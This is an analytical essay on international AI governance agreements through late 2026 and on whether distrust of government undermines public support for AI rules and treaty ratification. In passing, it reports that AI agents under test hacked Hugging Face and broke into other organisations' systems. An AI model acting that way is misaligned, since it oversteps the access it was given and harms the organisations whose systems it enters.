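Donald Trump was president again by the Paris summit of February 2025, where about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined, but their refusals are little evidence of a common cause, because their objections were nearly opposite. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, while the British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

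At the series' summit in New Delhi in February 2026, nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed a declaration. Because the declaration is voluntary, the United States could endorse it even though Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

All four texts are joint statements, one step above shared scientific assessment in how much they require of governments. None obliges a signatory to change a law, open a laboratory to inspection or delay a model. In practice, they have led to more meetings and the International AI Safety Report. They also led to a somewhat more demanding effort in November 2024, when nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI safety institutes to work on common methods for testing models.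 That work belongs with technical standards, although companies do not have to follow the institutes' recommendations.

### A binding convention without inspectors

One AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign.

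States that ratify the convention must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, governments can either apply the convention's rules directly or deal with the risks by other means. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments may exempt activities that protect national security. States report to one another on what they have done, but no inspectors check the reports.

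The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and it then binds only those that have ratified. The United States signed under President Joe Biden, four months before he left office, but has not ratified.

The convention is a treaty, a form near the top of the scale of coordination, but its requirements put it much lower, close to technical standards, because many of its members already protect the same rights in domestic law. It does not limit how powerful a model may be or how fast a company may build one. Whether a treaty is binding is therefore a poor measure of how much trust was needed to reach it.

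### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create two bodies, neither of which can give orders to governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who review the evidence and report each year without prescribing policy. This kind of shared scientific assessment is the least demanding form of coordination. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It commits participants only to discussion.

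The US government opposed even this. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel started work despite the American vote. According to Chatham House, the UN has a different weakness because its habit of deciding by consensus limits agreements to what the least willing member will accept.

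In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, on the Monday of the General Assembly's opening week, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

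Macron's call for stronger controls counts somewhat against the argument from distrust, because French trust in the national government is among the lowest in the West. But calling for controls is easy, and the 22-country declaration is another joint statement. France would also give up much less than the United States under a limit on frontier AI.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. In Beijing in May, they chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to manage economic disputes. They made separate arrangements for AI in September, when Xi made a state visit to Washington.

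The proposal for an AI alert system was public before Xi arrived. The system would let each government flag incidents that threatened national security. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Trump played down the prospects, writing that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

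*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted at the time that the leaders' talks had finished without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then published the outcomes of the talks. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to establish a communication channel for incidents. The fact sheet uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", throughout. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same two points but uses the term "artificial intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

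A crisis channel would require more of the US and Chinese governments than a joint statement, but in September they only agreed to create one. The published wording does not define an incident or specify who would be at each end. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash would count. The definition matters because the channel would most likely be used for ambiguous incidents. The researcher Christopher LaRoche called a hotline a step in the right direction. In his example, if AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese or American infrastructure, their home government would need a way to show that it had not ordered an attack.

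Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session of the dialogue in September. The governments set the next session for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. If they do, the dialogue will cover technical standards, although sharing a test method does not oblige anyone to use it.

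#### The Shenzhen meeting

The third meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought it was good to have at least minimal safeguards. When asked what minimal safeguards would involve, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The two men agreed on an attitude but signed nothing, so their agreement ranks no higher than a joint statement.

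The more specific result concerned weapons. The day after the meeting, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. The agreement goes beyond the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

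In principle this would be a limit, the second most demanding form of coordination. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to human control of AI in general and mentions no restriction on military systems. The same article asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would satisfy the rule or someone would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now it is an American official's description of a spoken agreement. It may still be useful because officers in both countries can cite it when they resist handing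 decisions to machines.

The United States and China remained rivals throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the dialogue with Beijing, directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The presidents met despite China's objection to the rule.

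#### Trump on rules and treaties

Trump's statements on AI regulation seem to contradict one another. In September he urged American companies not to slow down and told the UN that he would not accept any international scheme, days before his government agreed to a channel with China. In Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. During the same visit he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology almost completely good, but said it had "some bad elements" that needed watching.

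The statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to authority held by international bodies and to anything that would slow American companies. A bilateral channel with Xi involves neither. His government's endorsement of the voluntary New Delhi declaration also fits this reading. His remark about wanting regulations fits less well, but he attached no proposal to it.

His administration most often gives competition with China as its reason. Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, argued in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in that lead gives him room to approve talks. Chan also thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Neither explanation involves American voters'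 trust in their government.

### Autonomous weapons and the Miami summit

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN conference in Geneva also discussed machines and military force. They had spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to begin drafting international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to produce a text.

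Governments have so far committed only to the drafting, and have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. In September, ministers at a New York forum that Aguirre's institute co-sponsored had called for negotiations on a binding instrument. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The compromise sets a faster timetable than Washington proposed but does not promise a treaty. If the experts succeed, the rules could become the first multilateral limit on a military use of AI. They would probably not apply to the development of frontier AI, which is mostly done by civilian companies.

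The next chance for the American and Chinese presidents to go further is the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, but a detailed AI agreement there seems unlikely. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump expects Xi to attend. According to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), the host government has narrowed the agenda and has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. AI is one of three main themes, but NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes that theme as innovation, alongside deregulation and abundant energy. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi also still have to deal with tariffs and a trade truce that runs out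 on 10 January 2027.

### Distrust stayed level while policy changed

American trust in government hardly moved while US policy on international AI coordination changed several times. In Pew surveys from June 2023 to September 2025, between 16 and 22 percent of Americans expressed trust in the government. Over roughly the same period, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe convention, refused to sign the Paris summit statement, voted against the UN panel, endorsed the New Delhi declaration and agreed to a channel with China. Such a stable level of trust cannot explain those reversals. The change of president explains some of them, and differences between the arrangements explain others.

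The United States and China agreed to the dialogue and the channel in September 2026, when Gallup's measures of public trust in the US federal government were at record lows. Before the autumn meetings, Chatham House had judged that competition between the two powers had halted discussion of global AI governance, and that durable governance might emerge only in response to a crisis. Its view of the discussions now looks too bleak, at least for talks, but it may prove right about the need for a crisis, since the agreements followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

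Governments therefore coordinated in modest ways while American trust was close to its lowest, but they have not accepted major constraints. No agreement reached between 2023 and early December 2026 caps the training of frontier models, slows a company down or lets foreign inspectors into a data centre. The most demanding understanding, on military decisions, is unwritten and includes no way to verify compliance.

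Low trust could still be part of the reason. Trust stayed low throughout the period, so there are no high-trust years for comparison, and a more trusted American government might have attempted more. Rivalry explains this evidence equally well, and it also fits China's reluctance to accept inspections.

These agreements also needed little from the public. Trump and Xi could approve a hotline without seeking a Senate vote, raising prices or cancelling an AI model. A real slowdown would impose burdens that people could see, and American voters have not yet had to decide whether to accept them from a government that most of them distrust.

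## Whether people who distrust government oppose rules on AI

Social scientists have two opposing theories about how distrust of government affects voters' views on policy. According to one, distrustful people refuse policies that require sacrifices from them. According to the other, distrust makes people want more regulation, even from officials they think are corrupt. The argument from distrust depends on the first theory, because it starts from the premise that distrustful people will not support rules on AI.

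### Trust and sacrifice

In *Why trust matters*, the American political scientist Marc Hetherington developed the first theory to explain why US policy had moved to the right since the 1960s although the public's general outlook had hardly changed. He attributed the shift to a fall in political trust. The federal government runs most progressive programmes, so Americans supported those programmes less as they lost faith in it.

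Few voters study a policy closely, so most judge a new programme by whether they trust the government. If they do, they assume it will probably work, and if they don't, they assume it will waste their money. Trust hardly affects the views of people who stand to gain from a programme, because they have a reason to support it anyway. It matters for people who will give something up and get little back, since they have to rely on the government's assurance that the sacrifice is worth making. The sacrifice can be material, such as a higher tax, or ideological, as when a conservative has to accept a larger state. Trust should also matter only for issues that people are thinking about. Devine (2024), in *Does Political Trust Matter?*, calls these two conditions the cost hypothesis and the salience hypothesis.

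*Political trust and redistribution preferences* (Devine, 2024) reviews American studies that fit the pattern. Trust raised support for programmes aimed at racial minorities most among people who would not benefit from them. It affected conservatives' views of redistribution more than liberals', but it affected views of a tax cut only among people who favoured higher public spending. After the September 11 attacks, when Americans were thinking about security, trust no longer predicted their views on redistribution and instead predicted their views on foreign and defence policy. In an interview with the political science website Good Authority, Hetherington and his colleague Thomas Rudolph gave President George W. Bush's foreign policy as an example. Conservatives could support it without giving up their principles, so trust mainly affected whether liberals supported it.

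The theory predicts that distrust will barely reduce support for AI rules that seem to require no sacrifice. Most voters would see no sacrifice in a safety test that a handful of companies must pay for, so trusting and distrustful people should support it about equally. Distrustful people should be less supportive than trusting people once limits on AI mean lower incomes, slower medical progress or a smaller lead over China, and this gap should be widest among people who dislike regulation on principle. High support for rules in a poll that mentions no sacrifice is therefore not evidence against the theory.

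### Distrust and the demand for regulation

The second theory starts from the puzzling finding that people in countries with bad governments tend to want more government intervention. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) explains this with a mathematical model.

Some people in the model are civic, meaning that they avoid harming strangers, and the rest are uncivic. Anyone may start a business, which produces between 0 and 1, or a half on average. An uncivic owner also does harm *e* to everyone else, for example by polluting or selling dangerous goods. The public then votes on whether to regulate. If it votes to regulate, officials decide who may open a business, but they come from the same population, so some of them are uncivic. A civic official cannot tell which owners are civic, and lets nobody in because the expected harm exceeds the expected output. An uncivic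 official lets in any owner who pays a bribe of a half. Only uncivic owners are willing to pay, and only the more productive half of them can afford to.

If *α* is the share of civic people, society's net gain without regulation is 1/2 − (1 − *α*)*e*. With regulation, it is (1 − *α*)²/2 × (3/4 − *e*), because a business opens only when an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official and earns enough to pay the bribe.

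Suppose *e* is 1. If everyone is civic, society gains 0.5 from free entry and nothing from regulation, so nobody wants regulation. If nobody is civic, society loses 0.5 under free entry but only 0.125 under regulation, even though every official is corrupt, because the bribe keeps out the less productive half of the harmful businesses. Aghion and colleagues sum up the reasoning of people in a low-trust society as "Government is bad, but business is worse." In this example, the public prefers regulation once fewer than about 46 percent of people are civic.

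They found supporting evidence in up to 57 countries. Differences in distrust between countries account for about a third of the variation in the number of steps legally required to open a business. Within countries, people who distrust others are more likely to want the government to take more responsibility, and people who distrust companies, courts or civil servants are more likely to think competition is harmful. In a 2006 survey of former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were more likely to prefer a planned economy.

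Those countries also deregulated suddenly when trust was low. In the 1990s, after communist controls collapsed, the probability that someone there disliked competition rose by 29 percentage points. Frontier AI is a new industry rather than a deregulated economy, but the case suggests that people who distrust business do not welcome unregulated business just because they also distrust the state.

This evidence has weaknesses as a guide to AI. Most of it concerns trust in other people, while the argument from distrust is about trust in government. The link between distrust and regulation also disappears among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues believe that distrust increases demand for regulation and that heavy regulation increases distrust, so the correlations cannot show how large the first effect is.

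The theory predicts that people who distrust AI companies will demand rules whether or not they trust the regulator. In the model, regulation also stops honest owners from producing anything, but people accept that loss because they expect worse without it. Their willingness to give something up for AI safety should therefore depend on how much harm they think unregulated companies would do.

Someone can easily distrust both the government and AI companies, in which case both theories apply. Devine (2026) notes that the basic logic, that trust in government leads people to want more government, produces contradictory expectations. Distrust of human institutions might also make AI itself more attractive, as a replacement for officials whom people think biased or corrupt. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) raise this possibility in *Conditional Values*, a study of 40,960 people in 24 country samples.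 They found that optimism about science was the best predictor of favourable views of AI, while the role of trust depended on whom people trusted and where they lived. Their data cannot show whether anyone wants AI instead of officials, and they did not study support for regulation.

### An experiment in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, offers more direct evidence. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals with randomly varied features, to measure the effect of each feature.

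Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Before each set of three pairs, people read a short passage on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

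People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in roughly 43 percent of pairs. Where the aims differed, the results imply that people chose safety about six times in ten. People also preferred government to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but each of these preferences was only about a quarter as large as the preference for safety.

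People in the United States and China, the countries that matter most to a treaty on frontier AI, were the least enthusiastic about international rules. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Americans' preference for safety over innovation was among the strongest, but the Chinese preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. International rules were more popular for warfare than for work or policing, but Chinese respondents strongly favoured national rules even for warfare.

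Lundgren and Tallberg also found that the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Most legislators and diplomats belong to the first group, so they may care less about safety than voters do.

Before the experiment, all participants rated their agreement with the statement that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). The average was 5.3 overall and 5.4 in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg found that older people, better-educated people and people who thought AI risky were more supportive, but that trust in government made no statistically significant difference. With other characteristics held constant, people with high trust rated the need for regulation 0.12 points higher than people with low trust, with a margin of error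 from slightly below zero to about 0.28. People over 65 rated it 0.60 points higher than people under 35.

The result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument from distrust, in which people who distrust the government reject AI regulation in general. A survey of this size would have detected a large gap if there were one. The result is weaker evidence against Hetherington's theory, which predicts little difference between trusting and distrustful people when a policy requires no sacrifice from them. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing that AI requires regulation. The conjoint experiment came a little closer to a real choice, because people had to rank safety against innovation, but no proposal mentioned losing jobs or China gaining a lead.

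The estimate could also miss part of the effect of trust, because the researchers held constant how risky people thought AI was. If distrust of the government makes people more afraid of AI, and that fear makes them want rules, that part of the effect would count as an effect of fear. The estimate also pools all seven countries, including China, where people may overstate their trust. The analysis was exploratory, so someone should repeat it with a prediction made in advance.

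The results also do not clearly support the theory of Aghion and colleagues. It implies that people who distrust technology firms should want more regulation, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between distrust of these firms and support for regulation. They did find that people who thought AI was risky wanted more regulation, which fits the part of the theory about expected harm.

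About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding check of whether they had read a question fully. The preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably made the preferences look weaker than they are.

### American demand and American confidence

In February 2026, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that their government would regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. In a separate poll taken in the weeks around Pew's, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and only 8 percent said it had done too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*.

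About two-thirds of the public want more regulation, and about two-thirds doubt that the government can regulate well, so the two groups must overlap. If the two samples represent the same population, at least 32 percent of Americans belong to both groups. The same arithmetic gives at least 51 percent of Democrats and at least 14 percent of Republicans.

Public concern about AI had not eased by September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, in which 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Only 31 percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither.

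| Percent of US adults | All | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 | Pew Research Center |
| The same, February 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 | Pew Research Center |
| The same, February 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 | Pew Research Center |
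| Government has done too little to regulate AI, early 2026 | 65 | 53 | 77 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too quickly, September 2026 | 64 | 54 | 76 | Labow |

Democrats were more confident than Republicans in government regulation under Biden, but this reversed after Trump succeeded him. Democrats' doubts rose by 20 points, while Republicans' fell by nine. General questions about trust show the same partisan swing, so the answers would probably reverse again if the presidency changed party.

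Democrats now have less confidence in the government than Republicans do, yet they want more rules on AI. This is evidence against the idea that distrust makes people reject rules, but only weak evidence that it increases demand for them. Democrats tend to favour regulation of business anyway, and those who say that the government has done "too little" may simply be criticising Trump.

The table also shows that in both parties, slightly more people doubt the government than doubt the companies, which complicates the idea that Americans turn to the government because they think business is worse. But Pew asked whether the government would be effective and whether companies would be responsible, and people may worry less about an ineffective regulator than about an irresponsible company. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which people tended to doubt that AI companies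 would manage the technology responsibly on their own, and more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

People's fear of AI seems to affect their support for rules more than their opinion of the regulator does. Annenberg found that 83 percent of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country thought the government had done too little, compared with 43 percent of those who expected a very positive effect. That matches the findings in the seven-country survey.

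*Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, describes a survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. People first read a briefing and the best arguments on each side, which experts from both camps had checked. Then 74 percent said the United States should work towards a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. Support was 75 percent among Republicans and 77 percent among Democrats. At the time, Americans' trust in their own government was close to its lowest level.

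This is better evidence than an ordinary poll, because people had heard the case against the treaty before answering. The treaty also involved a real concession, since the United States was developing the weapons it covered. But the respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and they heard both sides in a calm setting. In a campaign over a real treaty, a party leader might tell supporters to oppose it, and few voters would read a balanced briefing.

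### Whether a change in trust changes opinions

The argument from distrust concerns a fall in trust, so supporting it requires evidence that people's opinions change when they lose trust. Showing that trusting and distrustful people hold different opinions is not enough.

Devine combined 61 studies with more than 3.6 million observations and found a small-to-moderate relationship between trust and policy preferences, including preferences on the environment. For immigration policy the correlation was 0.09, so differences in trust account for less than 1 percent of the differences in opinion. About 77 percent of the data came from surveys that questioned people only once. Such surveys cannot show whether trust shapes policy views, policy views shape trust, or something else shapes both.

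*Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?* (Peyton, 2020) reports three survey experiments that greatly increased people's political trust but barely changed their support for redistribution. The effects on support were about the same size as those in two placebo experiments.

Defenders of Hetherington's theory could reply that trust matters only when people must give something up. In *Political trust and redistribution preferences*, Devine tested that reply with four experiments on nearly 7,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each experiment altered people's trust in government, and Devine also told some of them that the policy would mean higher taxes. Trust still had a negligible effect on support for redistribution. Devine then followed 12,600 people in Switzerland over 19 years and found that when a person's trust rose or fell, their views on redistribution did not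 change with it, even years later.

Yet at any given time, trusting people in these data were more supportive of redistribution. Devine suggests that the link comes from stable features of individuals. Perhaps some people grow up both trusting and in favor of public spending. If so, neither a fall in trust in government nor a campaign to rebuild it would change support for a country's policies.

These results are the most serious challenge to the first link in the argument from distrust, but they concern redistribution in countries where people have argued about taxes all their lives. AI is newer and fewer people have settled views on it, so their opinion of a rule may depend more on whether they trust the person proposing it. Devine mentions a contrary result on redistribution, an American experiment from 2015 in which making people think about the government's failings slightly changed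 their opinions on transfers to the poor. Survey experiments also last only minutes, and a brief change in trust may affect opinions less than decades of disappointment. This objection applies less to the Swiss data, which cover changes over many years, but trust is unusually high in Switzerland.

### The comparison with climate policy

Climate policy resembles AI policy more than redistribution does. Both require people to give something up now to avoid harm later, and both work badly if other countries refuse to take part. Researchers have also studied public support for climate measures with obvious costs.

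Researchers commonly identify political trust as one of the main predictors of support for carbon taxes. People who distrust the government have reason to doubt that it will spend the money as promised. But across 51 articles covering 33 countries, the strongest predictors of support for climate taxes and laws were whether people thought a measure was fair and would work. Age, income and other demographic factors made very little difference. Fairness and effectiveness are partly up to the people who design a policy, which makes them easier to change than trust.

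In a conjoint experiment published in 2013, the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve tested how the design of a global climate agreement affected public support for it in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support fell as the cost to households rose. It was higher for agreements that included more countries, divided the costs in ways people considered fair, and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets. These features had similar effects in all four countries, although baseline support differed. Changing a treaty's terms could therefore win it majority support even if people's trust in their government stayed the same.

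Unlike a carbon tax, which drivers pay when they buy fuel, AI rules would impose most of their direct cost on a few companies. Many voters might even see slower AI as a benefit, because it could protect their jobs. Annenberg found that 41 percent of employed Americans were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, and CBS News found that people who wanted the government to restrict AI were especially likely to fear job losses.

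Other drawbacks of an AI slowdown would be harder to present that way. People could wait longer for medical treatments, and Annenberg found that 57 percent of Americans expected AI to help medical research. A slowdown could also reduce investment in data centres and the value of people's savings. If China did not slow down as well, the United States could lose its lead.

### Limits that cost something

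Losing the lead over China is the drawback of AI rules that American pollsters have come closest to testing. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for maintaining the rules was 79 percent among Republicans and 88 percent among Democrats.

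In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 percent wanted both the rules and the lead. In the CBS News poll, most Americans also wanted AI to slow down but wanted their country to develop it faster than China. These wishes conflict if the United States slows down alone. They are easier to reconcile if China slows down too, so an agreement binding both countries could appeal to voters who would reject a one-sided pause.

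However, "more slowly" is vague, and people may have imagined a delay of a few months in getting a better chatbot. The question was also about maintaining rules, which makes them sound like something the country already has. It did not specify the rules or the losses from slower development. Support could fall a long way if the question mentioned a recession or Chinese military superiority.

Vigers and Lall described a drawback of AI rules but compared people by party, not by trust in government. Lundgren and Tallberg measured trust but didn't mention a drawback. Deciding between the theories requires a survey that does both. Researchers could measure each person's trust in government, then describe a limit on frontier AI, randomly varying how much it would reduce jobs, household income or the lead over China, and whether China had accepted the same limit.

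If Hetherington is right, trusting and distrustful people will support the limit about equally when it is free, and support will fall faster among the distrustful as the price rises. If Aghion and colleagues are right, people who distrust AI companies will keep supporting the limit at prices others reject, even if they think little of the government that would enforce it. Devine's findings on redistribution suggest instead that a higher price will lower support by about the same amount in every group, in which case distrust would be a much smaller obstacle to a treaty than price.

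## Ratifying an agreement and keeping it after elections

Voters may favour a limit on AI, but a foreign government also wants to know whether the limit will win approval and outlast the leader who signed it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gives the standard account of the approval problem. Putnam compares a negotiator to someone playing at two tables. The foreign government sits at one. Legislators, officials, lobby groups and party colleagues sit at the other, and they will accept or reject whatever the negotiator brings home.

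The people who ratify a deal at home cannot change it without reopening the talks abroad, so they must choose between that deal and none. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets, the deals that would pass at home, overlap. Putnam uses "ratification" broadly. A trade union that refuses to cooperate with an austerity programme has in effect refused to ratify it, and in a country without elections an army can refuse ratification in the same way.

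He also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its promise because it benefits from cheating, from involuntary defection, in which it intends to keep its promise but cannot get the approval it needs. The argument from distrust is mainly about involuntary defection. The two can be hard to tell apart from abroad, because a leader who has changed his mind can blame the legislature.

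### Sixty-seven votes

A US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Consideration of Treaties*, 2026), or 67 votes if all 100 attend. Neither party has held 67 seats since January 1967, so a president needs votes from the other party.

Suppose the United States is negotiating over how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit American data centres. The other government will not sign for fewer than eight visits. All 50 senators from the president's party would accept up to 20. In the opposing party, 20 senators would accept up to 12, and the other 30 would accept none. Any deal with 12 visits or fewer would then get 70 votes, and any deal with more would get at most 50.

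| Situation | Deals that get 67 votes | Deals both sides accept |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Up to 12 visits | 8 to 12 |
| Distrustful voters push the 20 senators' limit down to 9 | Up to 9 visits | 8 or 9 |
| Distrustful voters push it down to 7 | Up to 7 visits | None |
| Four of the 20 refuse any deal this president signs | None | None |

In the second row, distrust helps the American negotiator, who can truthfully say that the Senate will accept no more than nine visits. The other government, which might have held out for 12, has to settle for less. Putnam gives an example from the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, when the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to like the result. With a little more distrust, however, the same tactic leads to deadlock.

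Party division does more damage than distrust in this example. In the last row, 66 senators still support a deal with 12 visits, and four partisan votes are enough to defeat it. Something similar happened in December 2012, when the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The convention drew heavily on existing American law, and Bob Dole, a former Republican leader, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it.

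Division at home can give a negotiator more options. Putnam imagines that 45 percent of voters will accept only deal A, 45 percent only deal B, and 10 percent either. Each deal would then win 55 percent against no deal, so the negotiator could get either one ratified. But his example assumes a simple majority, and both deals would fall short of the two-thirds the Senate requires.

The win-set also depends on what people think will happen without an agreement. Putnam argues that self-sufficient countries such as the United States have small win-sets because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail. A serious AI accident could enlarge the win-set by convincing people that they would lose more without an agreement, even if their trust in the government did not rise.

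Presidents can also win votes by offering legislators something in return. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines whether hawks find it easier than doves to ratify arms control. Doves tend to offer more, as President Barack Obama did in 2010, when he promised about $85 billion over a decade for America's nuclear weapons complex while seeking votes for New START. Another method is to add benefits that only a foreign government can supply. At the Bonn summit of 1978, President Jimmy Carter agreed to let American oil prices rise, which Congress had resisted, as part of a package in which Germany and Japan stimulated their economies. A president who wanted Senate votes for limits on AI might combine them with Chinese concessions on trade.

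### Fewer treaties and easier exits

American presidents have increasingly avoided sending treaties to the Senate. The Senate approved just over 15 a year on average between 1930 and 1999, according to Just Security, a website on national security law. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) reports that Bill Clinton submitted about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush 12 and Barack Obama five. Donald Trump submitted five in total in his first three and a half years, and Joe Biden three in his first two.

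This decline does not closely follow public trust. Clinton submitted treaties at the fastest rate of the five presidents, even though one poll during his presidency found trust in Washington as low as it was in 2025. Bush submitted about half as many a year, although trust rose sharply after the September 11 attacks. The political scientist Jeffrey Peake attributes the turn away from treaties to party polarisation, according to Clemson University, where he teaches.

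A president who wants to avoid the two-thirds vote has three alternatives:

- A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both houses. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, which would not have been enough for a treaty.
- A sole executive agreement binds the country under international law on the president's authority alone, but most lawyers think it can cover only matters that the Constitution leaves to the president.
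- A nonbinding agreement can cover almost anything and needs no vote, because breaking it violates no international law.

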